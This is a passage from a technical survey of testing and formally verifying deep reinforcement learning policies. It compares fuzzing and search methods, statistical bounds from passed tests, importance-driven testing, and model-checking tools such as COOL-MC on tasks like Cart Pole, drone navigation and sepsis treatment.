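The prediction comes from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. STARLA groups states together if the policy's action values for them fall into the same intervals, and the classifier uses only which groups an episode visits. In Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, this reduced about 250,000 recorded states to 1,035 groups, and the classifier was right 97 per cent of the time. With the finest grouping it was right only 63 per cent of the time, so the tester has to tune the size of the intervals. Such an abstraction can also guide falsification more directly,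 by identifying runs worth trying.

To create new episodes, STARLA joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at two states in the same group. It does not simulate the result at this stage, which saves time but can produce episodes that could never happen, so it runs every candidate at the end. If the policy departs from the planned episode, STARLA replaces the state the policy observes with the planned one, and rejects the episode only if the policy still chooses a different action.

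Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that real sensors are noisy too, and that the two states were usually similar. In Cart Pole, 94 per cent of such pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. This standard is loose, because it allows an angle of up to 41 degrees between the two lists of numbers that describe the states and ignores the overall scale of those numbers. Some of the failures that STARLA counts may therefore occur only if a sensor is wrong.

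STARLA needs the policy's action values and episodes from training, but not the network's weights. In 5,441 episodes of Cart Pole, it found 2,367 failures on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In 2,948 episodes of Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, it found 466, compared with 390. These episode counts exclude the 1,500 random episodes from which the search starts. With those included, STARLA's advantage falls from 32 to 25 per cent in Cart Pole and from 19 to 11 per cent in Mountain Car.

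Both policies failed often, so the experiment is weak evidence about policies that rarely fail. In random testing, the Cart Pole policy failed in a third of its episodes, partly because the standard reward has no special penalty for driving off the end of the track. Zolfagharian and colleagues also acknowledge that random testing may find more failures where simulation is fast, because it can run many more episodes in the same time.

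### Rare failures and uninformative rewards

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tackled a harder problem. They chose policies that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests and counted how many tests each method needed to find the first failure. Each test sets the starting conditions and then lets the policy run undisturbed, so any failure is one the policy could produce on its own.

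Pang and colleagues introduced one of the methods, MDPFuzz, in 2022. It keeps a pool of starting conditions, alters them slightly, and prioritizes those that lead to low rewards or to sequences of states unlike any seen before. It needs to observe states and rewards, but not the inside of the policy. Mazouni and colleagues re-examined it in a 2024 replication study and, according to Lin and colleagues, found that its model of which states are new is effective but slow.

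Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, uses no rewards, only the pass or fail result of each test. The tester first specifies which starting conditions they expect to be hardest, such as a tilted pole and a fast-moving cart. The algorithm begins in that region and spreads its tests evenly by placing each new one in a wide gap between earlier ones. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

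| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Tests to first failure: Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Tests to first failure: MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Tests to first failure: random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the rewards don't show which starts come close to failure. In Mountain Car, the failures lie in the middle of a region of low rewards, and MDPFuzz found them quickly. Prior Random Testing was slower because the tester's guess was slightly wrong. Lin and colleagues had expected the hardest starts to be at the valley floor, but the failures were to one side of it.

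The figure of 96 leaves out the testing needed to supply MDPFuzz with its initial 2,000 random starts, from which the policy had succeeded. Running 2,000 random tests at the Mountain Car policy's failure rate gives a 67 per cent chance of finding a failure before the fuzzing begins.

In the Humanoid task, where a simulated robot has to walk, a start consists of 47 numbers. MDPFuzz's check for new states took about 553 seconds per test, so Lin and colleagues switched it off for this task. Prior Random Testing still had the lowest average, but its lead over two other methods, a fuzzer called CureFuzz and an evolutionary search, was not statistically significant.

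Searching for the hardest starts can miss failures, because a policy sometimes succeeds from one start but fails from an easier one. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, report over 100 such cases for a Cart Pole policy, where the easier start had the pole closer to upright. Evenly spaced starts give a tester some chance of finding these failures.

Gimitest is a tool for running searches and has no search objective of its own. It wraps the calls that most simulators offer for resetting the environment and advancing it by a step, and lets a tester insert code before and after each. Gross and colleagues used it to run random testing, an evolutionary search and a version of MDPFuzz without coverage guidance on a Lunar Lander policy. They mapped the failures but gave no counts or budgets, so the trial does not show which search is most efficient. The maps show that the two guided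 searches, the evolutionary search and MDPFuzz, concentrated on particular clusters, while random testing revealed a wider weakness when the lander started with a push down and to the right.

### Repairing a policy with the states found

A failing test also shows where a policy needs more training. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) start from the boundary states at which a policy fails. They collect the steps near each of these states from the fuzzed runs, which include examples of getting past them safely, and retrain the policy on a mixture of these steps and its own experience. They gradually raise the share of collected steps from zero to a half to avoid an abrupt change in behaviour, then test again and repeat the repair if necessary.

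On the third level of Super Mario Bros., the first repair reduced test failures almost to zero, but the agents still earned little reward. They were now failing at a point the test suite did not cover. A second repair, with fuzzed runs from around that point, raised the reward and kept test failures low.

On the fourth level, the first repair fixed most of the original failures but introduced new ones elsewhere, making the agents less safe overall. After a second repair, only one test still failed, in three of the five repetitions. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training, as many as the repairs used in total, did not make the agents safer on either level.

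### What passed tests prove

The rule that it takes about $3/p$ runs to catch a failure of probability $p$ also works in reverse. Suppose a tester draws $n$ starting states independently from a fixed distribution, runs the policy once from each, and sees no failure. Setting the chance of this result, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

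Three thousand clean runs support a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent, because a policy that fails more often would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. The bound can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues' Humanoid policy failed in 0.112 per cent of random tests, so it has a 3.5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If it did, a tester would wrongly put its failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

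Even when the bound is correct, it applies only to the average over starting states. The Mountain Car policy failed in 0.056 per cent of random tests, so it has a 19 per cent chance of passing 3,000 such tests. Lin and colleagues fixed the random seed for every run, so the policy fails every time from some starts and never from the others. A claim about every start needs a proof, which importance-driven testing provides in addition to its tests.

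An adversary who can choose the start will choose one that fails, so a low average failure rate offers no protection. A change in the distribution of starts can also raise the failure rate. If no start becomes more than $k$ times as likely as in testing, the rate can rise by at most a factor of $k$. For example, a rate of 0.05 per cent could become 2 per cent if the failing starts became 40 times as common. The old tests don't bound the new rate if $k$ has no limit or if the environment changes, such as when the road is wet.

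Multiplying $1-p$ by itself $n$ times is valid only if every run has the same chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. Adaptive search violates this condition because it uses earlier results to choose the next test. A fuzzer might spend 3,000 tests on slight variations of one safe start, and finding no failures would then be little more evidence of safety than a single passed test. A search that targets real weaknesses may give better evidence than random testing, but estimating a failure rate when it finds no failures requires knowing how likely it was to find one if one existed. A suite of boundary states has a related problem because it is a fixed list, not a random sample of starts.

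A tester can use adaptive search to find failures and then draw a fresh random sample to estimate how often the policy fails. Each repaired policy needs a new sample, and a pass is weaker evidence after repeated attempts. If 14 successive versions of a policy each fail in 0.1 per cent of runs, there is about an even chance that at least one of them gets through 3,000 tests without a failure.

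## Proving safety by checking the most important states first

Thousands of test runs without a failure only put a limit on the average failure rate. To prove something about every run, an engineer needs a model of the environment, here a Markov decision process (MDP). The model may come from the designers' description of the task, from equations or from recorded data. If the model is finite, a computer can combine it with the policy and calculate how likely a failure is.

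### Querying every state the policy can reach

The direct method is to ask the policy what it does everywhere it can go. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, describe a tool that works this way. It starts in the initial state, queries the policy for its action, and adds every state to which that action can lead. It then does the same in each new state until no more appear. The result contains no choices, only probabilities:

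$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)).$$

A system of this kind is a Markov chain. COOL-MC passes it to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that computes the probabilities of events in such models. For the probability $x(s)$ of ever failing from state $s$, the checker sets $x(s) = 1$ in the failure states and elsewhere solves

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P^\pi(s' \mid s)\, x(s'),$$

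taking the smallest solution with no negative values. The answer accounts for every possible run, however rare. COOL-MC never looks inside the network, so a larger network only makes each query slower.

A later paper with the same main title, *COOL-MC* (2026), applies the tool to a policy that plans the upkeep of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), and all three share one budget. The full model has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions. Under the trained policy, only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions remain. Checking this smaller model took 51.1 seconds and gave a 3.55 per cent probability that at least one bridge fails. Checking the full model showed that the lowest achievable probability is zero, so within the model these failures are avoidable.

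The saving is sometimes smaller. In a task where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, the full model has 1,077,628 states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain still had a million states but only 29.3 million transitions, which Storm could handle. Building it took 3,106 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per state, and checking it took 226 seconds. Gross and colleagues also checked an 11-by-11 grid, whose chain had 1.77 million states, but the check failed on a 12-by-12 grid, whose chain had nearly 3 million.

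### Bounds that need no queries

A model checker can also leave the choices in a model open and compute the highest and lowest probability of an event over all possible policies. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a benchmark model of sepsis treatment built from about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, and at each step the policy picks one of 25 combinations of doses. The probability of survival is 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst.

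These bounds hold for any policy, including one not yet trained. Every policy would meet a requirement that the survival probability be at least 0.6, and none would meet a requirement of 0.9. An engineer could settle either question without any queries.

Whether a policy meets a requirement between the two bounds depends on its decisions. The policy that Gross trained reaches the maximum, 0.8751, as expected, because training replaced any action that was not optimal in the model. Confirming this with the direct method required querying all 717 states, since the policy can reach them all.

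Bounds also exist for a policy whose decisions are only partly known. COOL-MC computes them for a taxi with a coarse fuel sensor. If the sensor cannot distinguish fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows every action the policy would take at any of the three levels, and Storm calculates the best and worst case. The same calculation works when a decision is unknown because nobody has queried the policy in that state yet.

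### The importance-driven loop

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, start from the bounds for all policies and narrow them by querying the policy where its decision matters most. Their method, importance-driven testing, takes a finite model, a deterministic policy $\pi$, a safety property and a required probability $\delta$. It repeats five steps:

1. For every state, compute the highest and lowest probability of staying safe over all policies that the model still allows.
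2. Mark a state as safe if the lowest probability is at least $\delta$, and as failing if the highest is below $\delta$.
3. Stop if the two probabilities differ by less than a chosen $\varepsilon$ in every state, or if the budget of queries has run out.
4. Rank the states by how much the choice of action matters, and query the policy in the $m$ highest-ranked states.
5. In those states, delete every action that the policy did not choose, and return to the first step.

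The two probabilities are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Let $P_\sigma(s,n)$ be the probability that the property holds for $n$ steps from state $s$ under a policy $\sigma$, where $n$ may be infinite, and let $\Pi_i$ be the set of policies that agree with every answer received by round $i$. Then

$$e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,n) = \max_{\sigma \in \Pi_i} P_\sigma(s,n), \qquad e_{\mathrm{pes}}(s,n) = \min_{\sigma \in \Pi_i} P_\sigma(s,n).$$

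For the ranking, the model checker calculates the best chance of safety that remains after each action,

$$e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a,n) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s',n-1),$$

and takes the largest difference between any two actions:

$$\mathrm{rank}(s,n) = \max_{a,a'} \big(e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a,n) - e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,a',n)\big).$$

A state's rank is the gap between its best and worst action values, computed from the model instead of from learned values, so errors in what the policy has learned do not affect it. The rank is a difference in probability, so in a state of rank 0.3, the worst action lowers the best achievable probability of safety by 30 percentage points.

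The deletion in the fifth step is a change to the transition probabilities:

$$P^{(i+1)}(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P^{(i)}(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } s \text{ is not among the queried states or } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

### An example with two states

Suppose a policy must avoid failure with a probability of at least 0.9. In state A, the action "long" reaches the goal and "short" leads to state B. In state B, "careful" reaches the goal, while "fast" fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise reaches the goal.

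Before any query, the best policy stays safe with probability 1 from either state. The worst policy takes "short" and then "fast", so it stays safe with probability 0.7. Both states are undecided because 0.9 lies between 0.7 and 1.

The rank of B is 0.3 because the best chance of safety is 1 after "careful" and 0.7 after "fast". The rank of A is 0 because taking "short" there does not lower the chance of safety if the policy is careful afterwards, as the optimistic estimate assumes. With pessimistic estimates in the formula, A would also have a rank of 0.3, and the ranking would not show that the danger lies in B.

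The method therefore queries B first. The table shows what can happen, with $m = 1$.

| Answers so far | A: estimates | A: rank | B: estimates | B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 to 1, undecided | 0 | 0.7 to 1, undecided | 0.3 |
| B "careful" | 1, safe | 0 | 1, safe | 0 |
| B "fast" | 0.7 to 1, undecided | 0.3 | 0.7, failing | 0 |
| B "fast", A "long" | 1, safe | 0 | 0.7, failing | 0 |
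| B "fast", A "short" | 0.7, failing | 0 | 0.7, failing | 0 |

If the policy chooses "careful" in B, one query settles both states. If it chooses "fast", B fails and A becomes important, because "short" now leads to a state with a known weakness. The safety frontier thus grows backward from a dangerous decision to the states that lead to it. Backward reachability analysis does something similar with whole sets of states in continuous systems.

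Now suppose 1,000 states lead up to B in a line, and in each of them "long" reaches the goal and "short" leads to the next state. If the policy is careful in B, a single query proves all 1,001 states safe.

Suppose instead that the policy takes "fast" in B, "short" in the five states nearest to B, and "long" in the sixth. The method works backward through these seven states, querying each one. It needs no more queries because every state further back leads either to the goal or to a state that is certain to be safe. The number of queries depends on the size of the failing region, not the length of the line.

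For the braking car with the 10.5 m threshold, the method would find the stripes of failing states one at a time, working away from the obstacle.

### Why unqueried decisions do not weaken the proof

The pessimistic estimate is a minimum over every policy that agrees with the answers so far. The policy under test is one of those policies, so

$$e_{\mathrm{pes}}(s,n) \leq P_\pi(s,n) \leq e_{\mathrm{opt}}(s,n).$$

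If the left-hand side is at least $\delta$, the policy meets the requirement from $s$ whatever it does in the unqueried states. In the example, after the answer "careful", the engineer does not know whether the policy takes "long" or "short" in A, but both are safe, so the proof does not depend on that choice.

Each answer removes policies from $\Pi_i$, so the pessimistic estimate can never fall and the optimistic one can never rise. A state the method has marked safe therefore remains safe, and an engineer who stops early still has a valid proof for every state marked safe by then.

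For a "never fail" property with no time limit, the method cannot ignore a low-ranked state that matters once every rank is zero. At that point, no available action in any state lowers the best achievable chance of staying safe, so no sequence of actions can lower it either, and the two estimates are equal.

The same argument fails for goals such as "eventually reach the goal state". If an agent can either wait or go, its best chance of arriving is the same after either action, so the rank is zero, but the agent never arrives if it waits forever. Pranger and colleagues restrict the safety version of their method to properties about avoiding bad states.

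Small ranks can add up, so a run through 100 states, each with a rank of 0.001, can lower the chance of safety by up to 0.1. In the smallest of their safety experiments, Pranger and colleagues did not query states with a rank close to zero. Skipping these states cannot produce a false proof, because the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst action in every unqueried state, but it can leave some states undecided.

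The stopping rule can also leave a state undecided. With $\delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the loop may end while a state has a pessimistic estimate of 0.96 and an optimistic estimate of 1. The published description at one point mistakenly counts a state as failing if its optimistic estimate is at most $\delta$, whereas the algorithm correctly requires the estimate to be below $\delta$. Under the "at most" rule, every state would fail when $\delta = 1$, including those that are perfectly safe.

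### Results and running times

To find out whether the ranking helps, Pranger and colleagues ran the same loop with randomly chosen states in place of the highest-ranked ones. They also compared it with ordinary random testing.

The first task was a grid of 7 by 7 cells with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can face four ways, which gives 196 states, and it must avoid the lava with probability 1. For a policy trained from a single starting state, the method needed 33 queries in five rounds to prove 145 states safe and the other 51 failing. The random version queried almost every state on average. For a second policy, trained from starting states all over the grid, the method took one round and proved the policy safe from every state where safety was possible.

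In the second task, a drone has to reach a goal without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area. The model has 25,517 states, the required probability of success is 0.95, and a noise parameter sets the strength of the wind. The policies came from code by Badings and colleagues that designs safe controllers from a formal model, so this experiment did not test policies trained by reinforcement learning.

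Some states fail under every policy. The method can identify these before the first query because their optimistic estimates are below 0.95. The table counts only avoidable failures, which are states from which the tested policy fails but another policy would meet the requirement.

| Noise level | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with avoidable failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 775 |
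| Time with importance ranking (s) | 269 | 320 | 1,264 | 1,383 | 2,422 |
| Time with random order (s) | 1,793 | 2,227 | 2,570 | 2,844 | 4,016 |

The running times in the table come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 269 and 1,793 seconds for a noise level of "0.2515", which is not one of the five levels tested and looks like a misprint for 0.25. The appendix lists those times under 0.1 and gives 320 and 2,227 seconds for 0.25. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it has separate times for each level. Whichever is right, the ranking made the method about seven times as fast at the two lowest noise levels, about twice as fast at 0.5 and 0.75, and 1.7 times as fast at 1.0.

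Random testing with 50,000 queries found an average of 613 failed tests at a noise level of 0.75 and 1,120 at 1.0. These figures are not comparable with the 15 and 775 states because they can include starting states from which no policy would meet the requirement. A single failed run also does not show that a state violates the requirement, since a policy that stays safe 97 per cent of the time still fails occasionally.

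The speed-up is also weak evidence about whether the method is faster than the direct one. In the drone task, the queries took about 0.02 seconds in total, with or without the ranking. Computing the estimates took 74 seconds with the ranking and 185 seconds without it, and other work took up the rest of the time.

If the random version queried 500 states per round, as the ranked version did, it needed about 51 rounds to cover the whole model, with 3.6 seconds of model checking in each. An engineer could instead have queried all 25,517 states at once and checked the resulting chain once, probably in a few seconds of computing plus overheads. Pranger and colleagues do not report that comparison. Querying every state at once would probably also have saved time in the gridworld, where the random version queried nearly all the states but spent only 0.41 of its 25.6 seconds on queries. The ranked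 version took 12.3 seconds there.

The ranking's clearest benefit is that it reduces the number of queries, which matters most when each query requires a slow simulation, a physical experiment or a decision by a human expert. For a small network that runs in milliseconds, the direct method is hard to improve on as long as the chain fits in memory.

The method can also check performance, using expected reward instead of the probability of safety. Pranger and colleagues modelled part of Barcelona as a grid with 426 states, where an agent must drive to the Sagrada Família within 100 steps and obey the one-way streets. The crossings, where a wrong turn lengthens the route, ranked highest. Using the ranking cut the running time from 36.8 to 24.7 seconds for a policy that made mistakes at several crossings. For a policy that was optimal everywhere, the running time was about 9.8 seconds with or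 without the ranking.

### Is the choice of tests optimal?

The abstract of *Test Where Decisions Matter* lists "Optimal Test-Case Selection" as one of the method's two main properties, meaning that the method always evaluates the policy in the states most critical for safety. Since the ranking formula defines which states are critical, this nearly restates the algorithm. A stronger reading would be that no other order settles the states with fewer queries, but the paper's only theorem is that the algorithm terminates, because the two estimates coincide once every decision is known.

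The stronger reading is false, as we can see by adding to the example a state C that no other state leads to. In C, one action fails with probability 0.2 and the other always fails. C's optimistic estimate is 0.8, below the required 0.9, so C is classed as failing before any query. But C's rank is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, so the method queries C first, although the answer can't change any verdict. With a budget of one query, it would leave A and B undecided, even if querying B would have settled both.

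The query in C narrows the estimates for C, which helps anyone who wants to know how often the policy fails there. Someone who needs only verdicts could improve the order by leaving out states that cannot affect an undecided verdict.

The best order also depends on which starting states matter. Suppose every run starts in A, and the policy takes "long" there but would take "fast" in B. The direct method finishes after querying A, because "long" leads straight to the goal. Importance-driven testing queries B first and then A, so it uses an extra query on a state that this policy never enters. The answer for B would still be useful if something else, such as a fault, could put the system there.

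Querying in batches weakens the claim further. With $m = 500$, the method chooses 500 states from one ranking, and the answers for the first few might make querying the rest unnecessary. Smaller batches waste fewer queries but require more rounds of model checking. The experiments support the more modest claim that the ranking usually does better than a random order.

### Clustering and the loss of the guarantee

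For very large models, Pranger and colleagues group the highest-ranked states into clusters of similar states. They test only some states in each cluster, running the policy from each one for a number of steps. If any tested state leads to a violation, the method marks the whole cluster as failing. Otherwise, it marks the whole cluster as safe. In the next round, runs end when they reach the cluster and count as failing or safe according to its mark.

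An experiment applied this method to the Atari game Skiing, using a publicly available trained policy that had to avoid trees and poles for 200 steps. The model has about 2.2 million states, each made up of the skier's position, speed and ski tilt. The experiment clustered the states with a rank above 0.8 and tested 20 per cent of each cluster. The policy avoided collisions unless the test placed the skier too close to an obstacle.

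With an average of 25 states per cluster, the method needed up to five times fewer tests than without clustering. Larger clusters saved fewer tests, because one failure marked more states as unsafe and the method then had to do more testing around them. Clustering reduced the running time by a smaller factor, from 127 minutes to 86. It cut the time spent testing the policy from 36 minutes to 8.5, but only slightly reduced the rest of the running time, which went on estimates and other work.

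Testing only a sample of the states in each cluster saves work, but it means the method cannot guarantee safety. In a cluster of 25 states, the method tests five. If exactly one state in the cluster is unsafe, it misses that state with a probability of 80 per cent. If five are unsafe, it misses all of them 29 per cent of the time. Clustering assumes that a policy acts alike in similar states, but this assumption is least reliable near a decision boundary.

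An error in one cluster can also spread to other states. If the method wrongly marks a cluster as safe, it treats every run that enters the cluster as ending safely. The pessimistic estimates for the states leading there are then too high, and the method may mark those states as safe too. In the example, wrongly marking B as safe would produce a false proof for A.

Counting a safe state as failing is less dangerous than counting a failing state as safe. It happens when one state in a cluster fails its test, because the safe states in that cluster then count as failing too. Pranger and colleagues call the verdicts conservative for this reason, but the description fits only clusters in which a test fails.

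The tests are weaker evidence than the queries they replace. A query returns the network's action in a state, and the model then gives all the possible consequences of that action. A test run shows only one sequence of consequences, so in a random environment a state can pass its test and still violate the requirement. To keep the guarantee while making only one query per cluster, an engineer would need to prove that the network chooses the same action in every state of the cluster.

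### The need for a full model and a deterministic policy

Importance-driven testing may query the policy in only a few states, but its first round of estimates needs the whole model, with every action still available. The direct method builds only the part of the model that the policy can reach and queries the policy in every state there.

The full model of the 10-by-10 grid with moving obstacles did not fit in memory, so importance-driven testing would have failed on the same laptop before its first query. For the bridges, the full model has over 200 times as many transitions as the chain. More complicated properties, such as those in temporal logic, can make the model larger still. Marzari and colleagues point out that for temporal logic the checker has to combine the model with an automaton that tracks progress towards the property, and that the result can be exponentially larger than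 the original model.

Both methods also need an accurate model, but how accurate depends on the required probability. To prove that a policy is safe with probability 1, the checker only has to show that no possible sequence of transitions leads to failure. The model's probabilities can be wrong as long as it includes every transition that can happen. This applies to the gridworld result. The drone result is more fragile, because a small error in the wind probabilities could change a state's probability from 0.951 to 0.949.

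Gross gives an example of how such errors arise. The probabilities in the sepsis model come from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and clinical practice has changed since then. The model also represents each group of similar patients by their average, so a query shows what the policy does for the average patient, which might differ from what it does for a real one.

Neither method applies when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives this as the reason for recent work on verification without a model. These model-free methods give upper and lower bounds on how often the policy violates its constraints, and the bounds are less informative when they are further apart.

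Importance-driven testing also requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. If the policy in the example chooses "careful" and "fast" with equal probability, it fails from B 15 per cent of the time and violates the requirement. But a single query returns "careful" half the time, in which case the method would delete "fast" from the model and classify both states as safe. A policy that remembers earlier states causes the same problem, because its action in B may depend on how it got there. Adding the relevant history to the state solves this, but makes the model larger.

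Checking only the most probable actions of a stochastic policy can make an unsafe policy look safe. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, checked a policy for a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, in which a climber dodges falling objects. The probability of ever being hit was 1 for the policy as trained, but 0 when they kept only the most probable action in each state. With no time limit, a small chance of a hit can add up to certainty if it keeps recurring.

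Their version of the direct method includes every action that the policy might take and weights it by its probability:

$$P^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

This makes the chain larger. For Crazy Climber, it grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

Pranger and colleagues leave random policies to future work, but the same formula would fit into their loop if a query returned the action probabilities instead of a single action. Each queried state would then keep a mixture of its actions, weighted by those probabilities. Unqueried states would need no change, because the pessimistic estimate is already based on the worst single action, and a random mixture of actions can never be worse than that.

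## Building the finite model that a proof needs

Importance-driven testing and the direct method both start from a finite model. A gridworld has finitely many states, but a car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so an engineer has to sort the car's states into finitely many groups before a model checker can analyze them. A proof about the groups holds for the car only if the model allows everything the car can do.

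### The cost of a grid

The simplest way to form groups is to cut the range of each variable into equal intervals. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells, one with four has $10^8$ and one with six has $10^{12}$. At the 3 milliseconds per state that COOL-MC needed for the moving obstacles, $10^8$ states would take three and a half days and $10^{12}$ about 95 years.

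Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 16 in four dimensions and by 64 in six. Even very wide cells, with only two intervals for each of the 47 numbers in a Humanoid starting state, would number $2^{47}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$. The skiing model stayed manageable because a few variables were enough to describe each state.

A policy usually visits a small part of this space, so most of the cells are wasted. More efficient methods create cells only where the policy can go and split them only where detail matters. Methods that propagate whole sets of states forward need no grid.

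### Why the centre of a cell is not enough

Suppose an engineer divides the distance to the obstacle into cells 1 m wide and represents each cell by its centre. A car at 4 m/s covers 0.4 m between decisions. If it coasts from 12.5 m, the centre of the cell from 12 to 13 m, it reaches 12.1 m, which is still in that cell. The model therefore resets the distance to 12.5 m, and does so again at every later step. In the model, a car that never brakes stays 12.5 m from the obstacle forever, although the real car would hit it after about three seconds.

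A sound model has to include every cell that any state in the current cell can lead to. Coasting takes the states between 12 and 13 m to between 11.6 and 12.6 m, so the model must allow the car either to stay in its cell or to move one cell closer. Every real run then has a counterpart in the model, but the model also contains runs that can't happen, including the one in which the car never gets closer. These extra runs can't lead to a false proof of safety, but they can prevent the engineer from proving that a safe policy is safe.

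Probabilities need the same treatment. Suppose a policy chooses its actions at random, and at 10 m/s its probability of coasting rises from 2 per cent at 10 m to 10 per cent at 11 m. Coasting there makes a crash unavoidable, and the policy keeps braking once it has started. A model built from the centre of the 10–11 m cell gives a 6 per cent chance of a crash, so the policy appears to meet a 7 per cent limit that it exceeds near 11 m. If the model instead stores the interval from 2 to 10 per cent, the checker can use the worst value, 10 per cent, and the result is sound.

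The drawback is that the checker uses the worst value in every cell, even if no single run can meet them all. Suppose a run passes through two cells, each with a risk between 2 and 10 per cent, and a car at the dangerous end of one is always at the harmless end of the other, so that the two risks add up to 12 per cent. No real run then has a total risk above 11.8 per cent, but the interval model gives $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 per cent.

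### Interval models of neural policies

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker build an interval MDP for a neural network that outputs action probabilities. For each group of states $\hat s$ and action $a$, they compute bounds that satisfy

$$\hat\pi_L(\hat s,a) \leq \pi(a \mid s) \leq \hat\pi_U(\hat s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } \hat s.$$

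An optimisation program finds the highest and lowest raw scores that the network can give each action for any state in the group. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum, so these scores bound the probability. If the gap between the bounds exceeds a threshold $\phi$ for any action, the tool splits the group. It samples 1,000 states to decide where to cut, so that the policy behaves similarly across the states in each half.

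The highest failure probability in the interval model is then an upper bound on the real failure probability over a fixed number of steps $k$, for every starting state in the group. There is no matching lower bound, so a high value may mean that the policy is dangerous or only that the groups are too coarse.

The experiments show both the looseness and the computation required. One policy keeps a ball bouncing by hitting it, one controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and one balances a pendulum. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. To save time, the tool could merge a new group into an earlier one that contained it.

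| Task and number of steps | Shape of groups | $\phi$ | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Groups in model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 7,796 | 30 |
| Ball, 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 23,337 | 91 |
| Ball, 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 6,273 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | No | 0.12 | 5,895 | 52 |
| Cruise control, 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 |
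| Pendulum, 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 14,726 | 71 |

The first three rows use the same policy and starting states. The analysis with octagons proved that this policy never fails within 20 steps, but the analysis with merged rectangles gave a bound of 63 per cent. For cruise control, a stricter threshold cut the bound to about a quarter and nearly tripled the time. Seven steps is a short horizon for a car, but the table typically shows the largest number of steps that the tool could handle in three hours.

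### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction forms groups from yes-or-no questions about the state, such as whether $x \geq 7$ or $x \leq y$. Two states belong to the same group if they give the same answers to all of them. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann applied this idea to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022). Their tasks have whole-number variables with limited ranges, and an action may have several possible outcomes. The method works as follows:

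1. Choose the predicates and find every group that contains a starting state.
2. For a group $A$, an action $a$ and a possible next group $B$, ask a solver whether $A$ contains a state $s$ in which the policy chooses $a$ and from which $a$ can lead to $B$. If so, record a transition from $A$ to $B$.
3. Repeat this for each new group until no more appear.
4. If none of the groups contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

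A solver is a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Here, the constraints describe the group, the effect of the action and every neuron in the network. General solvers were too slow, so Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, which specialises in neural networks but treats whole-number variables as continuous. If Marabou returns a state with $x = 3.4$, the method runs Marabou again, once with $x \leq 3$ and once with $x \geq 4$.

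Each question covers a single decision, so it needs one copy of the network. Bounded model checking, which searches directly for an unsafe run of a given length, needs a copy for every step. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, it got no further than seven steps on any task except a small racing game. Listing the reachable states one by one took under a second for the racing game but ran out of memory on every other task.

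In this first version, people had to supply the predicates. Too few predicates lead to large groups and hard solver queries, while too many produce a huge number of groups. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists this manual work as a limitation, along with the need for a formal model of the task and for full access to the network's weights.

### Refining the groups after a false alarm

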